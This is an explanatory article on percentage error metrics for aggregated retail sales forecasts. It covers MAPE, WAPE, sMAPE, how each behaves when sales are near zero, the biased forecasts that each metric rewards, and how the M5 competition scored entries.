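# Percentage errors on aggregated sales: bias, instability near zero, and how the M5 competition scored forecasts

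## What is a percentage error on aggregated sales, and how is it computed?

A percentage error on aggregated sales is the difference between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, after both have been added up over products, stores or days. A chain that expected to sell 10,500 units in a month and sold 10,000 has an error of 5%. Companies use these errors to compare forecasting methods and to decide whether to spend more on forecasting. The same forecasts for the same products can have an error of 24% or 0%, depending on when they are added up. The organisers of the M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart's sales, scored entries by scaled errors instead of percentage errors.

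### Point forecasts, hierarchies and intermittent sales

Percentage errors measure the accuracy of *point forecasts*, which are single numbers for future sales. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a point forecast as a prediction of one statistic, such as the mean or median, of the distribution of possible outcomes. It calls the last known data point the forecast origin and the future period after it the horizon.

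A sales *series* is the record of sales over time for one product in one store, or for any sum of such records. A retailer can add the product-store series up to products, then to categories, and finally to the company total. Each way of grouping is a *hierarchy level*, and the most detailed one is the bottom level. Retail totals can usually be split by region and then by category, or the other way round, whereas a strict hierarchy splits in only one way. This difference doesn't affect the error metrics.

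If one model forecasts each product's sales and another forecasts total sales, the product forecasts probably won't sum to the forecast of the total. Forecasts that do add up exactly across levels, as recorded sales do, are called *coherent*. The simplest way to get them is to forecast only the bottom level and sum. Because "the forecast of the total" can mean either this sum or a separate forecast, anyone who quotes a percentage error on it should say which one they used.

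An *intermittent series* has many periods with no sales, which is common in daily data for one product in one store. *Small-Scale Demand Forecasting* (Zandhoff Westerlund, 2023), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology on a young manufacturer's weekly demand, found many such series at the bottom of a hierarchy of 583. The percentage error is undefined in periods with no sales because computing it means dividing by zero.

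### The formulas

Here $y_{it}$ is the sales of product $i$ on day $t$, $f_{it}$ is the forecast, and $N$ is the number of product-day cells. The error is $f_{it}-y_{it}$, which is positive when the forecast was too high, and *bias* is the average error. Many forecasters subtract the other way round, which flips the sign of the bias but doesn't change absolute errors.

The *mean absolute percentage error*, or MAPE, divides every absolute error by that cell's own sales and then averages the ratios:

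$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\frac{|f_{it}-y_{it}|}{y_{it}}$$

The *weighted absolute percentage error*, or WAPE, divides only once, at the end:

$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_{i,t}|f_{it}-y_{it}|}{\sum_{i,t}y_{it}}$$

WAPE is also called wMAPE or the "MAD/mean ratio". The second name comes from its formula, which divides the mean absolute deviation (MAD), or mean absolute error, by mean sales. If every cell has positive sales, WAPE is the average of the cells' percentage errors, weighted by sales. The textbook chapter *Error measures* points out that a company could just as well weight by cost or margin, so two firms that both report a "weighted MAPE" may have computed different things.

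The *aggregate percentage error* postpones the absolute value until everything is in one sum:

$$\text{aggregate percentage error}=\frac{\left|\sum_{i,t}f_{it}-\sum_{i,t}y_{it}\right|}{\sum_{i,t}y_{it}}$$

Some forecasters divide the error by the forecast instead of the sales. The *symmetric MAPE*, or sMAPE, divides each absolute error by the average of the two, $(f_{it}+y_{it})/2$, before averaging over cells.

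People use the phrase "aggregated absolute percentage error" loosely, and it could describe almost any of these measures. "Aggregated" may refer to the errors, in which case the phrase means a summary of many percentage errors, such as MAPE or WAPE. It may also refer to the sales, and then the phrase means the percentage error of a sum. The measures differ in the order in which they add, take absolute values and divide. MAPE divides before adding, while WAPE takes absolute values first, then adds, then divides. The aggregate percentage error adds before doing anything else, so a forecast that was too high for one product can cancel one that was too low for another.

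WAPE and the aggregate percentage error are in fact two ends of one family. Sort the cells into groups, and let $F_g$ and $Y_g$ be the summed forecasts and summed sales of group $g$. Then

$$\text{WAPE over groups}=\frac{\sum_{g}|F_g-Y_g|}{\sum_{g}Y_g}$$

This is the ordinary WAPE by product and day when each group contains one cell, and the aggregate percentage error when one group contains all the cells. The divisor is always total sales, so the result varies between groupings only because of how much the errors cancel within groups.

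### One example, worked through every version

Take three products over four days. A sells steadily, B sells now and then, and C does not sell at all.

| Product | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Sales, 4 days | Forecast per day | Forecast, 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 9 | 36 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 42 | 10.5 | 42 |

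The forecasts are coherent because the daily forecasts of 9, 1 and 0.5 add up to the total forecast of 10.5. Summed over cells, the absolute errors are 6 units for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. The table below shows the effect of doing more of the summing before taking the absolute value.

| Summed before taking absolute values | Absolute errors, added up | Divided by sales of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (WAPE by product and day) | 10 | 23.8% |
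| Days (WAPE by product over the period) | 8 | 19.0% |
| Products (WAPE of the total, by day) | 6 | 14.3% |
| Days and products (aggregate percentage error of the total) | 0 | 0% |

The 0% is correct because the forecast for A was 4 units too low over the period and the forecasts for B and C were each 2 units too high, so the company sold exactly the 42 units it expected. That total would have been fine for booking lorry space for the whole period, but a store that ordered by these forecasts would have run out of A and had two units of C left over.

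MAPE by product and day is undefined here because six of the twelve cells have zero sales. Some software drops such cells without warning. The remaining six percentages are 10, 25, 12.5 and 10 for A and two zeros for B, which average 9.6%. That looks like the best result apart from the 0%, but it leaves out product C. The sMAPE is defined, at 105.1%, but nearly all of it comes from the zero-sales cells, each of which counts as 200% whatever the forecast was.

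The level of aggregation affects MAPE too. For the daily totals, none of which is zero, MAPE is 15.0%, close to the WAPE of 14.3%. For the product totals over the whole period, the error is 10% for A and 100% for B, and C's again cannot be computed. MAPE without C is therefore 55%, while WAPE with C included is 19.0%. MAPE is so much higher because it gives B, with two units sold, the same weight as A, with forty.

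### Signed versions, and a metric per level

Some businesses leave out the absolute value. AWS's *Forecast error*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, defines forecast error as total actual sales minus total forecast sales, all divided by total actual sales. Apart from the sign, this is the aggregate percentage error. AWS offers it as a check for consistent over- or under-forecasting, which it can detect.

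The Chalmers thesis has a more elaborate relative, the "Percentage Sum of Errors per Level", or PSEL. For a hierarchy level $j$ with the set of series $\Phi(j)$, and with $n$ time steps in the horizon, Zandhoff Westerlund prints it as

$$\text{PSEL}_j=\sum_{i\in\Phi(j)}\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_{it}-y_{it})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}y_{it}}$$

Read literally, this is a sum of separate ratios, one for each series. In the three-product example it would add −10% for A to +100% for B and then break down at C. The thesis's results do not fit that reading. Each set of coherent forecasts in it has the same PSEL at all four levels. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, has a PSEL of −39.8% at every level from the company total down to single products. A sum of separate ratios would generally differ between levels. A pooled ratio, which divides the sum of a level's errors by the sum of its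 sales, must be the same at every level because coherent forecasts have the same grand total at every level. So the thesis almost certainly uses the pooled ratio, and PSEL is a signed aggregate percentage error.

PSEL is therefore an example of a per-level metric, but an odd one, because it differs between levels only when the forecasts don't add up. It was meant to show this and to check the volume accumulated over the four-week horizon. An average of three neural networks had a PSEL of +13.2% for the total, −1.6% and +28.9% at the middle levels, and −39.5% at the bottom. After an adjustment that made the forecasts add up, PSEL was +0.3% at every level.

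The product forecasts hardly improved. Zandhoff Westerlund's main accuracy score, a weighted sum of scaled absolute errors, went from 0.544 to 0.540 at the bottom level. This was a single four-week test at one company, so the size of the numbers is no basis for generalising. But the test shows the same problem in real data as the 0% error in the example, because the volume forecast was nearly perfect while the product forecasts were about as wrong as before.

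A per-level MAPE is a different measure. *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (2020) reports one for the levels of a product hierarchy. MAPE averages absolute percentage errors, so it can change with the level even when the forecasts are coherent.

### Why firms like percentages, and how many use them

Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2022), in *Retail forecasting*, attribute the use of MAPE mainly to ease of interpretation and comparability between series of different sizes, which matter most to people who must explain a forecast to non-specialists. An error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 and poor for one that sells 30. Expressing the errors as 0.75% and 50% makes the difference obvious.

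A percentage error also needs no benchmark, only the forecast and the actual sales. The usual alternative, a scaled error, divides the forecast's error by the error that a naive forecast made on past data. Whoever reports it has to keep that past data and explain to a sales director what "0.8 times the naive error" means. The main technical objection to percentage errors, that they break down when sales are at or near zero, mostly doesn't apply to totals, since a whole company rarely sells nothing.

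However, a percentage error has no benchmark, so it cannot show on its own whether a forecast was good for a given product. Stephan Kolassa, who worked on automatic forecasts for large European retail chains, wrote in the practitioner journal Foresight (2008) that "normal" MAPEs for weekly grocery sales, forecast one week ahead, ranged from 20% to 60% between companies. The spread came from things like promotions, fresh produce and the number of fast sellers. So although percentage errors can be compared between units of different size, this does not hold when some units are harder to forecast than others.

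Most of the evidence on how common these metrics are concerns MAPE, and it is weaker than the confident claims about it. In the same article, Kolassa called MAPE "certainly the most common measure used in sales forecasting". Hyndman and Koehler (2006) did not recommend it themselves, but noted in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that most textbooks did. According to Tichy's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) has served its duty*, a post on the site of the software vendor Blue Yonder, a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner found it the most popular metric in sales and operations planning. Fildes and colleagues found that most retailers in a small convenience sample used it. MAPE has remained in use, and Qu (2026) still had to argue to planners, in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, that it is useful but not enough.

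There is less evidence of how widely WAPE and the aggregate percentage error are used. Amazon's forecasting service, now closed to new customers, reports both WAPE and MAPE (AWS, *Evaluating Predictor Accuracy*). *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 55% of firms tracked "aggregated accuracy", but that phrase could refer to any of the formulas above. Nobody seems to have counted the firms that judge forecasts by the aggregate percentage error.

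Survey respondents also may not compute what they say they compute. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their MAPE. One month ahead, the average answer was 33% by product category and 40% by item, but only about half of the firms replied to either question. Some replies were so high that Weller and Crone suspected the firms had entered their accuracy (100% minus the error) by mistake. People who confuse error with accuracy will not reliably distinguish MAPE from WAPE. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, similarly complained that another survey gave an average error of 39% for consumer packaged goods without making clear how it was calculated. He warned that MAPE and WAPE can give very different results on the same data. For products A, B and C, MAPE is 9.6% with the zero-sales cells left out, and WAPE is 23.8%.

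## What happens to percentage errors when sales are zero or close to zero?

A percentage error divides the forecast error by actual sales, so it is undefined when a product sold nothing. If the product sold one or two units, the percentage error is defined but unstable, because a difference of one unit in sales can halve or double it. Unstable values are harder to notice in a report because they look like any other percentage, while undefined values leave a visible gap.

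### A product that sells once every ten days

Suppose customers buy a product one unit at a time, at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of 0.1 units a day. Its sales then follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of selling $k$ units in a period with mean sales $\mu$ is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. The product sells nothing on 90.5% of days, and the daily percentage error is undefined on all of them. Even a perfect forecast of zero gives zero divided by zero.

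Over 28 days the mean is 2.8 units. A forecaster who knows the true rate and forecasts 2.8 gets these results:

| Units sold in 28 days | Probability | Error in units | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 2.8 | undefined |
| 1 | 17.0% | 1.8 | 180% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 0.2 | 7% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 2.2 | 44% |
| 6 or more | 6.5% | 3.2 or more | 53% or more |

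The forecast is equally good in every row, and sales differ only by chance. The error in units is larger when five units sell than when one does, but the percentage error is about a quarter as large. The average percentage error over all periods with sales is 57%, and more than half of that comes from periods with a single sale. A retailer with 1,000 such products should expect about 61 undefined errors and 170 errors of 180% every four weeks, even if it knows every product's sales rate exactly.

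In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple forecasting methods to three real series, including the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. Some months had no sales, and many of the usual error measures came out infinite or undefined. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a huge percentage error when sales are near zero is not evidence of a bad model, because even a forecast very close to the actual value can produce one.

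When a product that normally sells well has sales close to zero, the usual cause is that it ran out of stock. If a store expects to sell 50 units and sells one before running out, dividing the error by actual sales gives a percentage error of 4,900%, which has little to do with the quality of the demand forecast.

### WAPE still depends on the sales rate

WAPE sums the sales before dividing, so it is undefined only if every sales figure in the sum is zero. This can still happen for a single slow product. The product above has no WAPE in 6.1% of 28-day periods, and in a period with one sale, its daily forecasts of 0.1 have a WAPE of 360%. If WAPEs like these are averaged over many products, a few products can largely determine the result. Summing errors and sales across products before dividing solves this, since 1,000 such products will sell close to 2,800 units in total over 28 days.

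But pooled WAPE has a floor that depends on how fast the products sell. Take a Poisson product with mean $\lambda$ below 1 and a forecast equal to $\lambda$. Since the forecast is right on average, the expected shortfall and the expected excess are equal, and the expected absolute error is twice either one. Sales can fall below the forecast only by being zero, which has probability $e^{-\lambda}$ and gives an error of $\lambda$. The expected absolute error is therefore $2\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and dividing by mean sales gives

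$$\frac{E|y-\lambda|}{\lambda}=2e^{-\lambda}$$

For larger means, the same argument gives a floor of $2e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{m}/m!$, where $m$ is $\lambda$ rounded down. When $\lambda$ is large, this is close to $0.8/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the floor halves when a product sells four times as much.

| Mean sales per day | Days with no sales | WAPE of a forecast equal to the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost none | 8% |
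| 10 | 0.005% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 181% |

If sales really are Poisson, no forecast of the mean can do better than these figures. A daily WAPE target of 10% for each product in each store is therefore impossible to meet unless the product sells at least about 64 units a day. A target of 75% would be demanding for a product that sells one unit a day, but even a very poor forecast could meet it for a product that sells 100.

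Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, showed how easily this misleads people who compare departments. They worked backwards from 28 days of recorded M5 sales to rates that could have produced them. The resulting artificial "forecast" fits the Poisson distribution in every department. Its WAPE was still 37% in one food department, where the average product sold 2.45 units a day in each store, and 77% in a hobby department, where it sold 0.32. By mean absolute error, food looked worse, at 0.90 units against 0.24 for hobbies. Depending on the metric, an analyst could have wrongly concluded that either department needed better forecasts.

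Their WAPE differs slightly from the one in the table above because they score the median of each forecast distribution instead of the mean. The median and mean are equal when the sales rate is a whole number. Below about 0.69 units a day, the median is zero. A zero forecast always has a WAPE of 100%, which is lower than the WAPE from forecasting the true mean of such a slow seller.

As a remedy, Tichy and colleagues group forecasts of similar size and compare each group's error with the error that Poisson-distributed sales would produce. They group by forecast rather than by actual sales because selecting days with high sales would make almost any forecast look too low. When they rated a machine-learning model this way, its forecasts for a household department were closer to what was achievable than those for the food department, even though their WAPE was higher (66% versus 57%).

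They found the same pattern in forecasts that their employer, Blue Yonder, supplied to the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. The data covered more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day in October 2023. WAPE was 37% for fresh food, 58% for food kept at room temperature and 75% for non-food products. Fresh products sold at twice the average rate, and non-food products at less than a third of it. Within groups of similar forecasts, WAPE differed little between the three categories. The analysis left out forecasts below 0.1 units a day, so it doesn't cover the slowest sellers.

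### How firm is the Poisson floor?

Real sales are usually noisier than a Poisson distribution predicts, because nobody knows exactly how many customers will come tomorrow and some customers buy several units. Tichy and colleagues report that 87.5% of items sold at Sainsbury's were bought singly and 9.8% in pairs. They say the Poisson assumption fails for bathroom tiles, because a hardware store sells none on most days and then a large number to someone who is renovating.

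Batch purchases can raise the floor a lot. If a product averages one unit a day but customers always buy ten at once, it has the same relative error as a product with 0.1 purchases a day, so the floor is 181% instead of 74%. Limited stock lowers the floor by cutting off the peaks in recorded sales, which makes forecasts look better than they are.

The floor is also much less informative for fast sellers. Tichy and colleagues call a WAPE of 20% disappointing for a product that sells 100 units a day, and it is far above the 8% in the table. But 20% is roughly "good" on the same paper's grading scale, which allows for extra noise that grows with volume. Most of the error for a slow seller is randomness in individual purchases, but things like the weather or the number of visitors account for more of the error for a fast seller. It is hard to know how much of their effect a better model could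 predict.

Tichy (2024), in *Forecasting Performance Objectives*, recommended the method to practitioners and argued that company-wide targets such as "10% error" are bound to fail. In a commentary printed with the article, the software executive Stefan de Kok agreed that sales volume distorts the usual metrics, but objected to calling the Poisson result "perfect" and preferred "Estimated Best". Two products with the same average sales can also differ in how predictable they are, for instance if one sells steadily and the other in rare large orders. De Kok's objections concern the lowest error achievable for a given product. They don't justify a single company-wide target, since batches and irregular orders make products differ even more.

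High WAPE figures are normal for daily sales by product and store. In *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reported WAPE instead of MAPE for M5 data because of the zeros. Their most accurate models scored about 70% at this level of detail. That would be very poor for a company total, but even the artificial forecast of Tichy and colleagues, which used the outcomes themselves, had a WAPE of 45% on the full M5 data.

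### The usual repairs

Forecasters have tried many ways to remove the zeros while still using percentage errors. The table applies some of them to the forecast of 2.8 units.

| Repair | 0 sold | 1 sold | 5 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 180% | 44% |
| Drop periods with zero sales | left out | 180% | 44% |
| Add 1 to the divisor | 280% | 90% | 37% |
| Cap at 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
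| Divide by the larger of forecast and sales | 100% | 64% | 44% |
| sMAPE | 200% | 95% | 56% |

**Dropping days with zero sales** makes MAPE computable but does nothing about small divisors. It also means that errors on those days are ignored. As *Error measures* notes, whether a company forecast 100 or 1,000 units for a day on which it sold none then makes no difference to the score, even though it may have produced the forecast amount.

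For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, this repair excludes nine days in ten. On the remaining days, the correct forecast of 0.1 has an average error of 90%. A forecast of 1 unit a day, which is ten times too high, has an average error of 2.5%, because the product nearly always sells exactly one unit on days when it sells at all. *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023) makes the general point that the treatment of zeros strongly affects both the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it. Two companies with the same forecasts and sales can therefore report very different MAPEs if their software handles zeros differently.

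**Adding a constant to the divisor** also removes the division by zero, but the result depends on the constant. If sales are zero and the constant is tiny, the ratio is still enormous. Li and colleagues, for example, measure how much forecasts move from one day to the next and divide this by the product's average sales plus 0.000001. The forecasts of their preferred model moved by about 0.2 units a day, yet the ratio averaged between 370 and 390. A product with no sales in the test period and forecasts that move by 0.1 units a day has a ratio of 100,000, so four such products in a thousand are enough to produce an average of 400. Li and colleagues warn that low sales inflate the ratio and treat it only as a relative measure. However, the improvement of 40% or more that they report in this ratio may still come largely from a few products that sold almost nothing.

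Adding a larger constant to the divisor makes the percentage error less extreme, but the error then depends on the unit of measurement. With 1 added to the divisor, a forecast of 2.8 units when nothing sells has an error of 280%. If the company counts the same product in packs of six, the forecast is 0.47 packs and the error is 47%. An ordinary percentage error doesn't change with the unit, which was one of the reasons for using percentages. Setting a minimum for the divisor instead doesn't affect the errors for high-volume products, but Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right minimum still depends on the scale of the series.

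Capping each percentage error at 100% stops a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also hides the difference between moderate and very large errors. If one unit was sold, forecasts of 2, 3 and 100 all score 100%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a smoother version, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, which applies the arctangent function to each ratio and so limits it to about 1.57. When sales are zero, every positive forecast gets that maximum.

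Dividing by the larger of forecast and sales has a similar effect. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010) gives a pooled version, which adds up the absolute errors, divides by the sum of the larger values, and subtracts the result from 100% to get a "forecast accuracy". In it, David Hawitt, a planning manager at a technology company, defended this divisor as easy to explain to colleagues who don't know forecasting. With this divisor, the pooled error for products A, B and C in the earlier example is 21.3%, compared with a WAPE of 23.8%. But when the forecast is above sales, raising it also raises the divisor. If ten units were sold, a forecast of 20 has an error of 50% and a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, although both are wrong by ten units.

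**Switching to sMAPE** gives a defined result for any positive forecast, but that result is always 200% when sales are zero. If the forecast is also zero, the ratio is undefined, and software normally sets the error to 0. The error then jumps from 0 to 200% if the forecast is even slightly above zero. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, the correct daily forecast has an average sMAPE of 197%, while a forecast ten times too high scores better, at 181%.

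SMAPE also has no single formula. The *SMAPE* documentation page for permetrics, a Python library, lists four variants because the literature has conflicting definitions.

Hewamalage and colleagues also discuss a modified sMAPE whose divisor cannot fall below a fixed minimum. With its default settings and zero sales, it distinguishes between small forecasts, scoring 0.1 at 33% and 0.5 at 167%, but barely between larger ones, scoring 5 at 196% and 50 at nearly 200%. They consider the measure ad hoc because the threshold has no theoretical basis. In 2025 Foresight published another such repair, a "sparse-proof" version by Slawek Smyl, with a reply in which Kolassa called for simulations of how any such metric behaves in different situations. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concluded that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should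 not use it.

**Using longer periods** is the only one of these repairs that deals with the cause, because it makes the sales figure larger. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, the chance of zero sales falls from 90% for a day to 50% for a week, 6% for 28 days and 0.02% for 84 days. The lowest expected WAPE for a forecast of the mean also falls, from 181% for a day to 99%, 48% and 28% for the longer periods.

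However, the metric then measures only the error in the 28-day total. A forecast that puts all 2.8 units on the first day has the same error as one that spreads them evenly, since errors on different days cancel. That is harmless if the company orders once a month, but it matters to a store that restocks every few days. Grouping 364 days into 28-day periods also leaves only 13 results to judge the forecast by. For very slow products, even 28 days is too short. At 0.01 units a day, 76% of 28-day periods have no sales. The period would have to be about 300 days long to bring that chance below 5%, and the store may have stopped selling the product by then.

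## Which forecast does each metric reward, and how biased is it?

Even when a forecaster knows the exact probability of every possible sales figure, the single forecast with the lowest expected error depends on the metric. It is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error and pooled WAPE, and a lower figure called the (−1)-median for MAPE. Sales distributions usually have many low values and a few high ones, so these three forecasts can be far apart, and only the mean is unbiased.

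### Finding the best forecast for a known distribution

If a product sells 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units a day, each with 20% probability, its mean and median daily sales are both 6 units.

For **squared error**, let $Y$ be the sales, $\mu$ their mean and $f$ the forecast. Then

$$E\left[(f-Y)^2\right]=(f-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(Y)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, and the other term is zero when the forecast equals the mean. The best forecast is therefore the mean, 6.

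Raising a forecast slightly increases its **absolute error** by that amount if sales turn out below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount if they turn out above. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as sales are more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which stops being true at the median. Pooled WAPE ranks forecasts exactly as absolute error does, because its divisor is the same for all of them, so the best forecast under both metrics is the median, 6.

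For **MAPE**, the same step of 0.1 units changes the percentage error by five percentage points if two units sell, but by only one if ten sell. Low outcomes therefore count for more. The best forecast is the median of a new distribution, made by dividing each probability by its sales figure and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In the example, the new probabilities are 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%, and the median is 4. A forecast of 4 has an expected MAPE of 49%, compared with 63% for a forecast of 6, the true mean. MAPE therefore rewards a forecast that is a third too low, even though the original distribution is symmetrical.

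Tilmann Gneiting proved a general version of this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011). If a metric multiplies each error by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast is the same summary as without the weight (such as the mean or median), but taken from the reweighted distribution. He calls the median after weighting by $y^{\beta}$ the β-median, so the best forecast under MAPE is the β-median with $\beta=-1$.

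Dividing by the forecast instead of by sales corresponds to $\beta=1$ and gives high outcomes more weight. The best forecast in the example is then 8, which is a third too high. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2016) warns that metrics of these two kinds can unintentionally encourage forecasters to be pessimistic or optimistic.

### How large the bias can be

Kolassa brought this argument to forecasting practitioners in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). In a later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), he used sales that follow a Gamma(2,1) distribution. This is a skewed distribution of positive numbers with density $ye^{-y}$. Its mean is 2 and its median is about 1.678. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, which has a median of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The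 expected errors of these three forecasts, and of a forecast of zero, are as follows:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | WAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | 2.00 | 54% | 127% |
| 1.678 (median) | 2.10 | 53% | 105% |
| 0.693 ((−1)-median) | 3.71 | 69% | 69% |
| 0 | 6.00 | 100% | 100% |

The forecast that WAPE rewards is 16% below the mean, and the one that MAPE rewards is 65% below it. The mean and the median have almost the same WAPE, so the incentive to forecast low is weak. The incentive is strong with MAPE, because a forecaster who knows the true mean can reduce the MAPE from 127% to 69% by cutting the forecast by two thirds. Even a forecast of zero has a lower MAPE than the true mean. This is because the percentage error is at most 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high.

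The gap grows as the distribution becomes more skewed. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a log-normal example in which the mean is about 4.5, the median about 2.5 and the forecast rewarded by MAPE about 1. That forecast is the (−1)-median, which for log-normal sales equals the mode, the most likely value.

In one extreme case, the (−1)-median doesn't exist, and the expected MAPE keeps falling as the forecast approaches zero. Gneiting simulated this case with 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset that averages about 1 and is often very close to zero. He compared a "statistician", who always forecast the true mean for the day, with a "pessimist", who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. The pessimist's absolute error was also slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.97.

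### Slow sellers

Metrics conflict most on intermittent series because a forecast of zero can score well on some metrics. Suppose a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. It sells nothing on 61% of days, so its median is zero. The table compares three constant forecasts for this product. MAPE leaves out days without sales, and sMAPE counts a zero forecast on such a day as an error of zero.

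| Daily forecast | Mean squared error | WAPE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 0.5 (true mean) | 0.50 | 121% | 56% | 153% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 143% | 12% | 128% |

A company that compared these forecasts by WAPE would choose the forecast of zero, which is useless for deciding how much to buy. It would choose a forecast of 1 if it used MAPE, which is twice the product's mean sales. Only squared error would lead it to choose the true mean. The M5 organisers used this argument for scoring squared errors.

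MAPE rewards too high a forecast here because dropping the days without sales leaves mostly days with one sale. For faster sellers the zeros matter less, and the downward pull of dividing by sales takes over:

| Mean sales per day | Best forecast for squared error | Best for WAPE | Best for MAPE without zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
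| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If MAPE excludes days with zero sales, the forecast that minimizes it is exactly 1 for every product that sells less than about 2.2 units a day. That forecast is ten times too high for the slowest-selling product in the table, correct for a product that sells one unit a day, and half the true figure for one that sells two. At five units a day, the forecast that minimizes MAPE is 20% too low. Because the bias changes direction, adding a fixed percentage to every forecast can't correct it.

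The bias under WAPE also jumps, because the Poisson median goes from 0 to 1 when the mean passes 0.693. Just below that mean, WAPE rewards a forecast that is 100% too low, and just above it, one that is 44% too high. Scoring mean forecasts with WAPE therefore penalises a system that was designed to report means. Tichy and colleagues use medians for WAPE instead.

Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* gives a small simulated example in which about 60% of periods have no sales and the rest have sales of about 30 units. The author used the first 100 periods to calculate an average and the last 50 to test it. A forecast of zero had a lower mean absolute error than the average (12.4 versus 15.4) but a higher mean squared error (418 versus 265). The post adds that these effects aren't limited to models trained to minimise a particular error. If a company trains ten models by any method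 and keeps the one with the lowest absolute error, it is still selecting for forecasts close to the median.

### Totals and averages of WAPEs

The aggregate percentage error of a total is an absolute percentage error whose divisor is a single, large sales figure. That figure is also random, so the best forecast is again the (−1)-median, now of the total. It is lower than the mean, but usually by a much smaller proportion.

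For the total sales of two independent products whose sales each follow a Gamma(2,1) distribution, Kolassa's commentary gives a mean of 4 and a (−1)-median of 2.674. The (−1)-median is 33% below the mean, compared with 65% for one product. As more such products are added, the mean grows but the gap stays close to 1.3 units. The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is therefore about 7% below the mean for ten products and 0.7% below it for a hundred.

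These figures assume that the products' sales are independent. Promotions, holidays and weather can move many products together, which leaves even a total of thousands of products uncertain. When the two Gamma products have a correlation of 0.78, the best forecast of their total falls to 1.667, or 58% below the mean. The bias depends on how uncertain the total is. If the total follows a Gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the aggregate percentage error rewards a forecast about 1.3% too low. With a standard deviation of 30%, it rewards one about 12% too low. The bias is therefore minor for a stable company total, but it could matter for a new category or a single store.

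A random divisor can also return when a company averages the WAPEs of separate series. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, warns that this average is a different statistic from pooled WAPE. The two can reward very different forecasts. Suppose a retailer launches 1,000 products, of which 600 will sell 10 units a day and 400 will sell 2. Nobody can tell in advance which products will do well, so the retailer has to give them all the same forecast.

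| Forecast for every product | Pooled WAPE | Average of the products' WAPEs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 160% |
| 6.8 (mean) | 56% | 115% |
| 2 | 71% | 48% |

The median, 10, minimizes pooled WAPE. Averaging separate WAPEs divides the error for a product that sells poorly by a small number, so over-forecasting that product adds far more to the score than under-forecasting one that sells well. The best forecast therefore falls to 2, as it would with MAPE.

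This happens because the forecaster doesn't know the divisor in advance and because the divisor is small exactly when sales are low. Weights fixed beforehand don't have this effect. If a company gives one product ten times the weight of another because of last year's revenue, the best forecast for each product stays the same. Averaging WAPEs also has less effect when the period is long and sales are steady, since each product's total is then nearly certain.

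### An experiment with three forecasters

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, tested whether common metrics can identify a sensible forecast for intermittent series. In four simulations, demand occurred in each period with a probability of 20% or 50%, and its size was either almost always one unit or "lumpy", varying widely around an average of 3.9 units. In a fifth, demand was always zero or one but came in streaks.

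Prestwich and colleagues compared three forecasters over 100,000 periods. *Exponential smoothing* moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure. A variant of *Croston's method*, which is common in commercial software for intermittent series, smooths the size of sales and the time between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed time. The third forecaster always predicted zero. The researchers assumed that a good metric should rank Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the all-zero forecast last.

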